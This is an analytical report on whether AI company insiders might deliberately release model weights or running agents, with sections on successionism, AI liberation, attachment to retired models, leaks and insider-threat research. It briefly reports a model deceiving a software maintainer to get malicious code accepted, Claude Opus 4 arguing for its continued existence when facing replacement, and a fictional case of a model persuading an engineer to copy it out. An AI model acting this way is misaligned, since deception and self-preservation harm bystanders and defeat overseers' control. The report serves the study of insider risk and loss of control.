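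Larger figures usually refer to support for "handover", which means entrusting the direction of society to a very capable AI that humans have judged benevolent. Its supporters expect people to survive and live well. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate from the writer Ruxandra Teslo's essay *Handing over humanity* (2026) that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with more support inside the companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so the figure is a newcomer's impression. Teslo also reports overhearing people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed, but judges that successionism doesn't seem popular or common.

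| Who made the estimate | Group | What its members accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | AI developers | Causing human extinction for the sake of other goals | More than 1%, perhaps up to 10% |
| Critch, as AI Frontiers reports | AI professionals | Extinction, because AI will be fitter | About 5% |
| Critch, as AI Frontiers reports | AI professionals | Extinction, because AI will be morally superior | About 10% |
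| Teslo, as Williams reports | AI safety community | Handover, with humans surviving | 30–40% |

People inside the companies also disagree about handover. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic who say some employees there agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A spokesperson answered that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine it. Amodei then called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams doesn't believe the denial, but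 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and notes that the safety researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have also come out against handover.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do hold very influential positions. He also said that such sentiments were a staple of conversation among AI researchers at dinners and parties. These claims are compatible, since people can enjoy discussing an idea even if few of them believe it.

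The New York symposium suggests something similar. Vox's reporter met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, Musk's AI company. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said cheerfully that he was okay with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. But people who attended did not necessarily agree with this view. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the audience that AI should remain a tool for people. Faggella thanked him for his courage and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

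Public remarks can also be ambiguous. In October 2026 Musk, who had once opposed Page on this question, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as an endorsement of replacing humanity. The post could also mean that humans will have achieved something great, whether or not they are still around to see it. Musk has also backed technology to boost the human brain to help people keep up with machines.

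No published survey appears to have asked the staff of AI companies whether they would welcome being replaced. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers asked how likely human extinction was, but a respondent who gave a high probability could have been a successionist or could have feared that outcome. A useful survey would have to ask separately whether people expect AI to replace humanity, whether they would accept it, whether they would want to hasten it, and whether they would break the law to do so, because someone could expect it and still answer no to the other questions.

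Even on a good questionnaire, people may lie about a view that could get them fired. Pollsters sometimes deal with this by showing half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many of the statements they agree with, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share who hold the sensitive view. But the method is imprecise. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, a survey of 2,000 employees would have a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points, which is too large to tell 1 per cent from 10.

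Narrowing the range may not be worth much effort, because Critch's 2024 figures don't measure how many of the people who are okay with extinction would act on that view. Among the 2,500 people in the earlier invented example who had both access to the weights and the skill to use them, his figures would mean that between 25 and 250 are okay with extinction. The expected number ready to act would be one if one in 25 of the smaller group would act, or one in 250 of the larger. The actual fraction could easily be one in a hundred thousand.

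### Michael Druggan's departure from xAI

Michael Druggan worked at xAI until 2025. AI Frontiers reports that he expressed accelerationist opinions on X and shortly afterwards announced there that he no longer worked for the company, which he attributed to posts "relating to my stance on AI philosophy". The case involves only opinions he posted under his own name, where his employer could read them, and nothing suggests that he planned to release a model or break any other rule.

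The case is therefore no evidence that successionists are dangerous, but it does show that an employee can face consequences for stating the view. AI Frontiers suggests that AI companies may cut ties with staff who voice such opinions because of the bad publicity, and that accelerationists may keep quiet as a result. One dismissal or resignation is limited evidence of a wider pattern, and xAI may be unusual because Musk has long argued with successionists. But if others decided to keep quiet because of this case, it is now harder to learn how common the view is, and screening staff by their beliefs would mostly identify the candid ones.

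Someone who publishes their views is also not the most likely person to act on them secretly, because anyone planning a theft has good reason not to draw attention to the motive.

### Whether a successionist would want to release a model

Faggella's condition that the successor be worthy is hard to meet. Somebody who wants the universe to be full of conscious, happy or wise beings would have to be confident that a particular model was conscious or would lead to something that was, and that it would still care about the right things after years of copying and changing itself. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the kind of AI to which one could comfortably cede the future will not appear by default. The result could instead be a machine that turns everything into paperclips, leaving no art, philosophy or conscious beings. He thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes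 the same work as making an AI we could trust, so a successionist who accepts his argument should want that work finished before anyone releases an AI system.

Many supporters of handover would want people to confirm first that the AI was aligned, meaning that its aims were the ones they intended. Teslo quotes a recent essay in which Alexander says he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first determined to their own satisfaction that it was fully aligned. An employee who secretly released a model would make that judgement for everyone, without the tests to support it. The model would probably also be unsuited to succeed humanity. If a company trains its models not to undermine human oversight, as Anthropic says it does, anyone who stole one to serve as a successor would first have to train that out, and could damage the model's good qualities in doing so.

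AI Frontiers presents a counterargument. If the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge of everything permanently, utilitarians who thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future wellbeing might be tempted to release AIs that shared their values and could take control. If they waited, they might never get another chance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a believer thinks waiting carries a 30 per cent chance that humans will shut AI out forever, and that otherwise there is an even chance of a worthy successor. The risk of a shutout lowers the chance of a worthy successor from 50 per cent to 35 per cent (0.7 × 0.5). Releasing a model now looks better only if that model has more than a 35 per cent chance of becoming a worthy successor, which seems very optimistic for a system its own makers don't fully understand. A believer would have to be almost certain of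 a shutout before releasing a poor candidate looked better than waiting. A failed release would also probably make the public much more eager to shut AI out, so it could bring about what the believer feared.

The argument from fitness is less of a restraint. If whatever survives deserves to survive, there is no need to check a model's character first, and the release could even serve as the test. Price's essay attributes to Page the view that digital minds should be off the leash so that the best minds can win, and a biologist at the New York symposium also spoke of taking AI "off the leash". Both were talking about how society should treat AI in general, not suggesting that anybody steal a model. But an insider who took the idea literally and applied it to one system would have little reason to wait for a better one. The remaining restraint would be the insider's confidence that the fittest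 will win in the end without help.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* treats successionism as one way for people who build AI to live with the worry that their work is dangerous. More common ways include telling themselves that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first. If this is right, some developers hold the belief mainly because it makes it easier to keep doing a well-paid job, and they are unlikely to give up that job to commit a crime.

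These arguments suggest that successionism alone is a weak motive for deliberate release. A successionist would be more worrying if they were also convinced that time was running out, had unusual faith in one model, or believed that the model was being wronged. That last belief is part of AI liberation, and a person can hold it without any view on whether AI should replace humanity.

### Influence without breaking any rules

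An insider who wants AI to succeed humanity can pursue that goal legally, and more effectively than by stealing a model. They can argue for it at work, help decide what values a model learns, favour designs that give AI more independence, or rise to a position where they set policy. By staying at the company they can influence every later model, whereas releasing one is a single attempt that probably ends in prison. A podcast guest whose views Qureshi summarises points out that very few people have the technical ability to build frontier AI, so those few could end up making decisions for whole civilisations based on their personal beliefs.

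AI Frontiers calls this influence a severe insider threat in its own right. It is most concerned about utilitarians, whom it considers more dangerous than accelerationists because they are more numerous among AI leaders and because a theory about kindness sounds harmless. It argues that utilitarians could do harm without wanting human extinction, because they might risk human safety if protecting it meant giving up an enormous amount of future wellbeing. The public, most of whom reject utilitarianism, would have had no say in that gamble. The essay suggests that once AI can do most AI research and companies depend less on particular people, the government could block such insiders' influence.

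The evidence that utilitarian thinking is more common among AI leaders is thin. The essay cites Critch's figures of 10 and 5 per cent, but these describe AI professionals in general, and someone can think AI will be morally superior without being a utilitarian. The essay also points out that many people who shape AI systems come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But people can belong to a movement without accepting the most extreme conclusion that can be drawn from its philosophy. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

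Calling this an insider threat also stretches the term far beyond theft, leaks and sabotage. An employee who argues openly for a policy, whether or not they win, is using their position as the employer intended. If the label covered everyone whose moral views might affect an AI system, it would cover Eigenists as well, and security staff would have to decide which philosophy was safe. Employees who feared being treated as a threat would have a reason to stop saying what they thought, and if they did, their colleagues could no longer argue with them.

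AI Frontiers is still right that people who obey every rule can cause harm. A chief executive who believed that AI should replace humanity could do far more to bring that about than someone who stole a model's weights, and securing the weights would not help. But colleagues, regulators and voters can resist an attempt made in the open. When Mills reported the views inside Anthropic, its chief executive had to answer for them in public the same day.

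The clearest difference between influencing a company's decisions and subverting them is deception. A researcher who secretly alters training data so that a model favours other AIs has subverted the company's decision, even if they take no files from the company and share the philosophy of a colleague who persuaded it to give its models more freedom.

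## Freeing AI systems, and other convictions that could lead to a release

A successionist can wait for a better AI, but someone who believes that a company is already mistreating an AI system has a reason to act now. That belief is central to AI liberation, the view that AI systems have interests or rights that justify freeing them from their owners' control.

Other insiders might be attached to one particular model, think that powerful models should belong to everyone, or hope to frighten the public into taking AI seriously. These convictions would probably lead to different acts, only some of which would leave an AI system under nobody's control.

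### From possible sentience to a duty to free

The argument for liberation usually begins with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A sentient being has interests, because its life can go better or worse for it. The company that owns an AI system trains it, sells its work and switches it off without its consent, and hardly anyone would accept such treatment of a person. Daily Philosophy's *When Is an AI System Sentient?* asks whether exploiting machines is a form of slavery. Someone who answers yes may recall that people were right to break the law to help slaves escape. On that view, an employee who could get the system out would seem to have a duty to try.

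A critic can reject this argument by denying that the system has interests. Chatbots often describe themselves as lonely or afraid, but they learn from huge amounts of text in which people describe those feelings, so they would probably produce such sentences whether or not they felt anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), compares finding a mind in a chatbot to seeing a face in the moon. A company can also train a model to deny having feelings, so what a model writes about itself is poor evidence either way. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic calls itself uncertain about the moral status of its models. At least one frontier developer therefore does not rule out that its models suffer, though this is far from believing that they do.

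Even if a system has interests, release may not serve them. Copying a model leaves the original working for the company, so releasing the copy ends none of the treatment that the releaser objects to. The released copy would need computers and money while people tried to shut it down, and a criminal who captured it could retrain it for work it would once have refused. It is hard to know whether that would be better for the system than answering customers' questions.

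Suppose the system has interests with probability *p* and, if it does, release would help it by an amount *g* with probability *q* and otherwise hurt it by the same amount. The expected benefit to the system is then *p*(2*q* − 1)*g*. If *q* is one half, the expected benefit is zero, even for someone certain that the system is conscious. Evidence that a model can suffer would raise *p* but have little effect on *q*.

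Release could also harm other people. With invented values of 20 per cent for *p* and 75 per cent for *q*, the expected benefit is a tenth of *g*. If *g* is worth as much as a human life, and release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, the expected loss is one life, or ten times the expected benefit. A believer could answer that a released agent might copy itself a thousand times, and that every copy would count. The expected benefit would then be a hundred lives, which would outweigh the expected loss unless a thousand uncontrolled copies made a disaster more than a hundred times as likely.

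There is some evidence that freeing an AI system could endanger other people. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a UK government test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 set up fake accounts and emailed a real software maintainer to get malicious code accepted. A bystander noticed, and the maintainer refused the code. A person planning to free such a model would have to explain why it would behave better when nobody is monitoring it.

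Someone who thinks in terms of rights might refuse to weigh costs and benefits, on the grounds that owning a person is wrong however well the owner behaves. But most people accept that a state may quarantine a patient with a deadly infection, even though the patient has done nothing wrong. The holder of a right to freedom also normally decides whether to exercise it, so the releaser would need to know that the system wanted to leave. The main evidence would be the system's own statements, which are unreliable for the reasons Marcus gives.

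### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known insider to conclude that an AI system was a person is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google. He began working on LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, in autumn 2021 and tested it for prejudice on subjects such as religion. He then questioned it further out of personal interest, and its replies included statements that it had a soul, got lonely and feared being turned off. Lemoine, also a Christian mystic priest, said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, according to Bloomberg (2022).

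Lemoine took the matter to Google first. In a blog post quoted in BigDATAwire (2022), he says he gathered evidence with help from outsiders, including Margaret Mitchell, a former member of Google's AI ethics group, before going to senior staff. He told NPR that a vice president laughed at him. Google says it investigated his claims and found them baseless.

Lemoine also invited a lawyer to his home to talk to the chatbot. He maintains that LaMDA asked for a lawyer and chose to retain this one (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). He said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, which Google denied. He also said that the lawyer later backed off for fear of losing his licence. Google complained that Lemoine had also talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about the company's allegedly unethical activities (Fortune,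 2022).

Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic* reports that Google put Blake Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for discussing LaMDA with people outside the company. He went public only after that, with blog posts, interviews and a transcript of his conversations with the chatbot. Google fired him in July and called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to TechTarget.

Lemoine broke Google's confidentiality rules because of what he believed about an AI system. No published account suggests that he copied LaMDA's weights, ran the model outside Google or helped anyone else to do so, and Google's complaints about him include no such accusation. He told NPR that he never had access to the system's inner workings, and he lost access to the chatbot when his leave began.

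The transcript is weak evidence for Lemoine's conclusion. He assembled it from several chat sessions, and the version e-flux (2022) published marks some of his lines as edited. In one edited line, he tells LaMDA he assumes it wants more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. A system trained to continue conversations would probably agree.

Google could have met all the requests that Lemoine passed on from LaMDA without releasing the model. According to the philosopher Story (2022), in *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient*, they included that researchers ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, that Google treat it as an employee, and that it learn transcendental meditation. In 2023 Lemoine still believed that some AI systems were sentient, but he compared the place he hoped AI would have in human life to that of dogs, as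 Mollman (2023) reports in *A.I. needs 'a new space in our world,' says fired Google engineer*. Since dogs have owners, this comparison falls well short of a wish for AI systems to have none.

Lemoine tried to persuade his managers, a lawyer, legislators and finally the public, all under his own name. This fits a belief that AI systems are persons, since persons can have lawyers and legal rights. The case is less informative about what someone with the same belief and access to the weights would do, because Lemoine never had to decide whether to release them.

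It is also a poor guide to how many insiders think this way today. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had made such a claim. But Google's statement covers only people who spoke up, and chatbots have become far more convincing since 2022. Mitchell, who thought LaMDA only mimicked human speech, predicted that more people would perceive consciousness in such systems.

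### Attachment to one model

A person can want to save a model because they are fond of it, even if they have no theory of AI rights. Companies regularly retire old models, and a user then loses something they talked to every day. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many ChatGPT users complained that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within days to bring it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman as writing that users' attachment was "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technologies.

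Some AI company staff seem to share the feeling. In the same month, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse, with eulogies and flowers, for Claude 3 Sonnet, a retired Anthropic model. Government Technology's *Which recently retired AI model had a real funeral?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI employees attended. Some may have come for the party, which ended with a mock resurrection. Better evidence is that Anthropic describes another model, Claude Opus 3, as "beloved" by many users inside and outside the company. Neither source shows how strong the attachment was, or whether anyone who felt it could copy the weights.

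An employee with access to a favourite model's weights could keep a copy when the company retires it, which an ordinary user could not do. The copy would often be of an old model, which limits the danger. Anthropic released Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026. Open-weight models trail the frontier by less than those 22 months, so by then anyone could download something more capable. Copies of internal versions are a greater worry, because a company may replace those versions while they are still close to the frontier.

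Levy and colleagues imagine a scenario of this kind. A respected security engineer at an AI company comes to rely on an internal model for emotional support and hides this from coworkers. The model expresses sadness that a newer version will replace it. The engineer abuses a position of trust to copy the model, intending to use it alone and carefully. Months later the company finds that the model was badly misaligned, but the copy is still outside its control.

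The scenario is fiction, written to help experts estimate risks. The engineer doesn't intend a release, since they mean to stay in control of the copy. The scenario matters because the engineer's motive arises on the job, whereas the illustration of access, skill and motive treated motive as something people bring with them. The staff with the most access may also spend the most time talking to internal models, and a persuasive model could create the motive in someone who already has the access and skill.

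Some evidence supports parts of this. Anthropic has reported that in fictional tests Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and that it strongly preferred ethical means but misbehaved when the test left it no ethical options. Levy and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who had an incentive to win, but they expect frontier models to have an extremely low tendency to manipulate people by default.

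They asked eight experts about this scenario and four others, in which a model misleads a chief executive, a research director, an engineer and a security analyst. The median expert rated four of the five scenarios realistic or very realistic. On average, the experts thought access to a scheming model would raise the chance of the bad decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with access to an honest one. But they disagreed about whether emotional bonds would have much effect, and those who doubted the scenarios pointed to monitoring and other practical barriers. Eight people's estimates about written scenarios can't establish how often these events would happen.

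Companies can give employees who are attached to a model less reason to release it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every later one in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. The reasons it gave include possible harm to the models, the loss to users, and the risk that models will misbehave to avoid replacement. It did not mention employees, but the promise to keep the weights also gives them less reason to try to rescue a model from deletion.

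Continued access to a retired model probably comforts people who miss talking to it more than knowing that its weights are stored. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it, and arranged for it to publish weekly essays after the model expressed a wish to share its reflections. It did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows with their number. Each model a company preserves also adds a security risk, because somebody could steal its weights.

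### The view that powerful models should belong to everyone

Some people don't think a few companies should control the most powerful models. They may distrust the companies, want independent scientists to examine the models, or believe knowledge should be free. This view is common and respectable in software, and several companies publish their weights by choice. But it could also lead an employee to release a model that their company had decided to keep closed.

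An early leak shows how little it can take to release a model. In February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA language models and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people outside the programme began to run and adapt the models. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, so the motive is unknown. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

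In January 2024 a model of unknown origin called Miqu appeared online. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Miqu was an old Mistral model built on Llama 2, and the leaked copy was quantised, meaning that someone had rounded its numbers to make the file smaller. The Decoder reports that it still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which would help the company trace a leak to its source.

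The Mistral leaker worked for a customer, and the LLaMA files probably came from someone Meta had approved. Both would count as insiders because they had trusted access to the weights, so people outside a company's staff can also be in a position to leak its models. But it is unclear whether either person acted from conviction. Mensch called the Mistral leaker "over-enthusiastic", which could mean that the employee was excited about a good model and wanted to share it. Both models were also behind the best of their time, and neither leak is known to have led to a deliberate release.

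Someone who leaks a frontier model because they believe in openness may strongly oppose uncontrolled agents, but they could not control what other people did with the weights. In the earlier invented figures, 50 people have both the skill and the motive for a deliberate release, and publishing the weights would give the model to all of them. A well-meaning leak could therefore add more danger than a handful of insiders who wanted to release a system.

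### A demonstration to wake the public

An insider might also release a system because they fear AI. Someone who thinks the public is ignoring a catastrophe could decide that a small disaster now would prevent a large one later. People have suggested that a wish to prove a danger real was also a motive in the anthrax case. This reasoning would appeal to employees who worry about safety, whom a company might least suspect. No AI insider is publicly known to have tried this.

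The plan would be hard to carry out safely, because an agent capable enough to shock people might also be capable enough to escape the limits its releaser had set. A weaker agent would be easy to stop, but the public response to ChaosGPT suggests that it would frighten nobody. The releaser would probably want a way to switch the agent off, so the act would not at first be a deliberate release in the strict sense. If the switch failed, it would become an accidental loss of control.

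After a staged incident, the public might also blame the culprit and wrongly conclude that AI is safe when honest people control it. Employees who had raised concerns openly would then have a harder time being heard, and companies would have a reason to watch them.

Real incidents make it less necessary to stage one as a warning. The UK AI Security Institute published its own report on the Mythos 5 test, so people can already read about a model that deceived strangers without being told to. A believer could reply that the public has read such reports and done too little. But someone who thinks this way is badly placed to judge how much of a shock would be enough, because every muted reaction would seem to justify a larger demonstration.

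### What each conviction would lead a person to do

| Conviction | Most likely unlawful act | Who would control the model afterwards | What could make the act seem unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems deserve freedom | Set an agent running | Nobody | Credible protection for AI systems' interests |
| This model must not be lost | Copy it and keep it | Whoever took it | Preserved weights and continued access |
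| Powerful models belong to everyone | Publish the weights | Anyone who downloads them | A decision by the company to publish |
| The public needs a shock | Stage an incident, perhaps with an agent | The person who staged it, unless it went wrong | Public tests and honest incident reports |

Only AI liberation leads fairly directly to a deliberate release. Weights on a disk do nothing, so someone who wants an AI to live freely has to run it and then give up control of it. A successionist with unusual faith in one model would have to do the same. Releasing a running AI is also the most demanding act in the table, because the AI would need computers and money from its first day, whereas publishing a model takes little more than an internet connection once the file is out of the company.

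People may hold several of these convictions at once. Someone fond of a particular model could come to believe that it is suffering, and someone who began by keeping a private copy could later decide to let it run. Levy and colleagues note that their engineer might equally have believed that the AI was sentient and deserved to be free.

In most of these cases, the insider must first copy the model's weights, so a company that makes copying difficult protects itself against releases made for several different reasons, without asking its staff what they believe. The exception is when an employee starts an agent on the company's own machines.

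Even the engineer who only wants to keep a favourite model would create an unintended danger. A private computer is much easier to break into than an AI company's servers, and a thief who stole the weights might not share the engineer's affection for the model or use it as cautiously.

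## How a trusted employee comes to act: findings from insider research

Someone who believes that an AI system deserves its freedom, or ought to replace us, would still have to decide to commit a crime, prepare it while working beside people who trust them, and go through with it. There seem to be no studies of how people move from conviction to action inside AI companies. The best available evidence on how often this happens comes from research on spies, saboteurs and terrorists, some of whom are closer comparisons than others.

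### The critical path

Many analysts of insider cases use a model called the critical path. Shaw and Sellers set it out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal in 2015. They reviewed what investigators had learned about past offenders and repeatedly found the same four elements, in roughly the same order.

The path begins with personal predispositions, which are weaknesses a person brings to the job. These include a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgement, trouble getting on with people, a record of breaking rules, and ties to people who might want what the organisation has. For instance, a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies found that 20 had problems with alcohol.

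Personal, professional or financial stressors then put pressure on these weaknesses. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. In another study, 78 per cent of spies had at least one bad event at work, such as a poor performance review, before they first contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed anything over.

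The next step is concerning behaviour that supervisors or colleagues could have noticed. In a study of attacks on computer systems, four in five offenders had already come to their employer's attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments and security violations.

The last element is a poor response by the organisation. Managers often do nothing, because privacy rules keep information from them or because colleagues don't want to ruin someone's career. The US Army demoted Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010, and took away her weapon, but did not remove her access to classified information. Managers can also make things worse by overreacting. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked it. When caught, he blamed the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

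According to Shaw and Sellers, the risk grows as these factors accumulate. Very few employees in any organisation experience all of them, and even those who do may stop moving toward a harmful act if someone helps them or their circumstances improve.

A hostile act usually takes preparation, and other people often know about it. In a study of insider attacks on financial firms, somebody else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the plan in 31 per cent of cases. These people could warn the company, but an employee acting from conviction would probably confide in people who share that conviction, and they may be less inclined to report the plan.

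Shaw and Sellers also report that dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of the sabotage in a study of infrastructure computer systems. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed crimes by computer programmers in 2008 and counted ten who were still employees at the time, though some had planted code to go off after they left. A deliberate release would differ from these crimes because a former employee can damage a system they know but can't copy weights they no longer have access to. The most dangerous period is probably between when an employee first expects to lose access and when the company removes it.

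The model also fits some motives better than others. It describes a troubled person pushed towards betrayal, mostly by events a manager would recognise as upsetting, such as a divorce, a debt or a bad review. For someone convinced that an AI system is a person, the worst event of the year might be the company's announcement that it was retiring an AI model, and few managers would think to ask how that employee was coping.

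### Offenders without a comparison group

All the percentages above describe people who had already committed an offence. They don't show how common offending is among people with a given trait, which is what a company would need to know to judge its own staff.

The study counted 20 spies with alcohol problems but did not count how many of their honest colleagues drank too much, so it cannot show whether alcohol problems are more common among spies. Hindsight makes warning signs even harder to judge. Shaw and Sellers treat a history of travel as a possible warning sign and give the example of Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba. She had spent a university year in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Thousands of American students spend a year in Madrid, and nobody examines the travel history of those who don't become spies.

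Suppose 1,500 people have access to something valuable and one of them will eventually steal it. If the thief has an 80 per cent chance of showing concerning behaviour first, and a tenth of the others show it at some point for ordinary reasons, the company will notice about 150 people. The chance that a person picked at random from that group is the thief is less than 1 in 180. These numbers are invented, but a tenth is probably a low estimate of how many people are ever late, quarrelsome or careless with a password.

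The records also leave out many offenders. CERT has collected more than 700 cases of sabotage, fraud, theft and espionage, and according to its *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, a US court had found the insider guilty in each one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) likewise excludes incidents that a court dismissed or the parties settled. Neither set would include an insider whose employer quietly let them go to avoid embarrassment.

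People who spy from conviction may be especially hard to catch, because many take no money that an investigator could trace. Walter and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba for three decades without payment. Ben-Ami Kadish, a US Army engineer, gave documents to Israel, and the FBI arrested him 23 years after he stopped.

Shaw and Sellers call the ability of their critical-path model to predict who will do harm "not well established", and they leave it to future research to test whether events happen in the order it proposes. Martin and Mercer (2025) say in *I'm Sorry Dave* that much of personnel security has only a limited basis in evidence. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes how practitioners have kept refining the critical path for some 20 years. More cases of insiders who did harm could improve the model's description of how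 they came to act, but can't show how often this happens, because that also requires counting the people who had the chance and did nothing.

### Money, grievance and divided loyalty

Case files are better evidence of why offenders acted. The longest American series is from a US Defense Department research centre. Herbig (2017) used it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* to analyse 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences in those years. She identified each person's sole or main motive from published sources.

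| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Other, such as pleasing someone or coercion | 11 (16%) | 9 (12%) | 8 (12%) |

Among people who began spying after 1990, divided loyalties were almost as common a motive as money overall. Of the 22 who had a single motive, nine acted from divided loyalties and seven for money. Sixty-eight per cent of the whole group received no payment. A large share of recent spies therefore did not act for money.

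But Herbig's category of divided loyalties includes anyone who put another country or a cause before the United States, so it covers people helping the country they were born in as well as communists and supporters of terrorist groups. Of the 30 people since 1990 for whom divided loyalties played any part, 17 were naturalised citizens. The share who acted mainly for an idea must therefore be lower than 35 per cent, but her tables don't show how much lower.

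Someone who released an AI system out of conviction would have most in common with the members of this group who acted from ideology. Montes told the court that she "felt morally obligated" to help Cuba defend itself. Kadish said he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Herbig notes that these offenders often describe their crime as help and play down the damage. Someone who thought they were rescuing an AI system would probably do the same.

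Herbig warns that assigning motives is subjective, and that spies tend to view their own past favourably once caught. The share of cases attributed to each motive also changes as new cases are added. The Washington Times (2008) reported an earlier study of hers in which ideology or foreign allegiance was the main motive of 17 of the 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990, or 46 per cent. In her 2017 figures, which also start in 1990, the share is 35 per cent of 67. Taylor and Snow (2010) thought that ideology was waning as a motive while money and disgruntlement grew, which fits the 1980s much better than the years since. Herbig's data end in 2015, so they can't show whether divided loyalties have kept rising.

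The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* examined insiders who sabotaged the computer systems of organisations that run critical infrastructure. Revenge motivated 84 per cent of the attacks, and in 85 per cent the insider had a documented grievance against the employer or a coworker, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *Insider Threats* (2005). Among the programmers in CERT's 2008 review, ten wanted revenge and four wanted money, while others sought recognition or excitement. Ideology isn't among the motives listed in either source.

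Copying a model's weights resembles espionage more than sabotage, so the espionage figures are probably the better guide to motives. An employee who started an agent on the company's own machines might be closer to a saboteur. Either employee could be moved by both grievance and conviction. Two-thirds of Herbig's offenders since 1990 had more than one motive, compared with about a third of those who began before 1980, and she notes that disgruntlement often accompanies a stronger motive. An employee who thinks the company mistreats its models and has also been passed over for promotion has two reasons to act, but may mention only the mistreatment.

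Another of Herbig's categories, ingratiation (the wish to please somebody), is relevant to employees attached to a particular model. It played some part for 22 of the 67 people who began spying after 1990. Several were helping a husband, lover or parent. Herbig also quotes a CIA study on how a skilled handler (the officer who manages a spy) reassures the spy and builds a relationship that feels intense and personal to the spy. The engineer in Levy and colleagues' scenario came to rely on an internal model much as a spy relies on such a handler.

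Coercion was the main motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody who began later. Herbig attributes the decline to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe, where the authorities could threaten spies' relatives, and to the growing acceptance of homosexuality, which ended a common form of blackmail. AI companies might create a similar opening for blackmail if employees can lose their jobs for holding unpopular opinions about AI, because someone could threaten to expose those opinions.

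### Radical opinion and radical action

Research on terrorism deals more directly with the step from belief to action. After 11 September 2001, several influential models described radicalisation as a staircase or a series of stages leading up to violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) objected that these models explained little about that step, the hardest one, and proposed two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action.

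The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, to those who sympathise with it, to those who think violence in its defence is justified, and at the top to those who feel a personal duty to take up violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, to legal activists, to people who break the law for the cause, and at the top to those who attack civilians. People can skip levels in both, and a high place in one doesn't imply a high place in the other.

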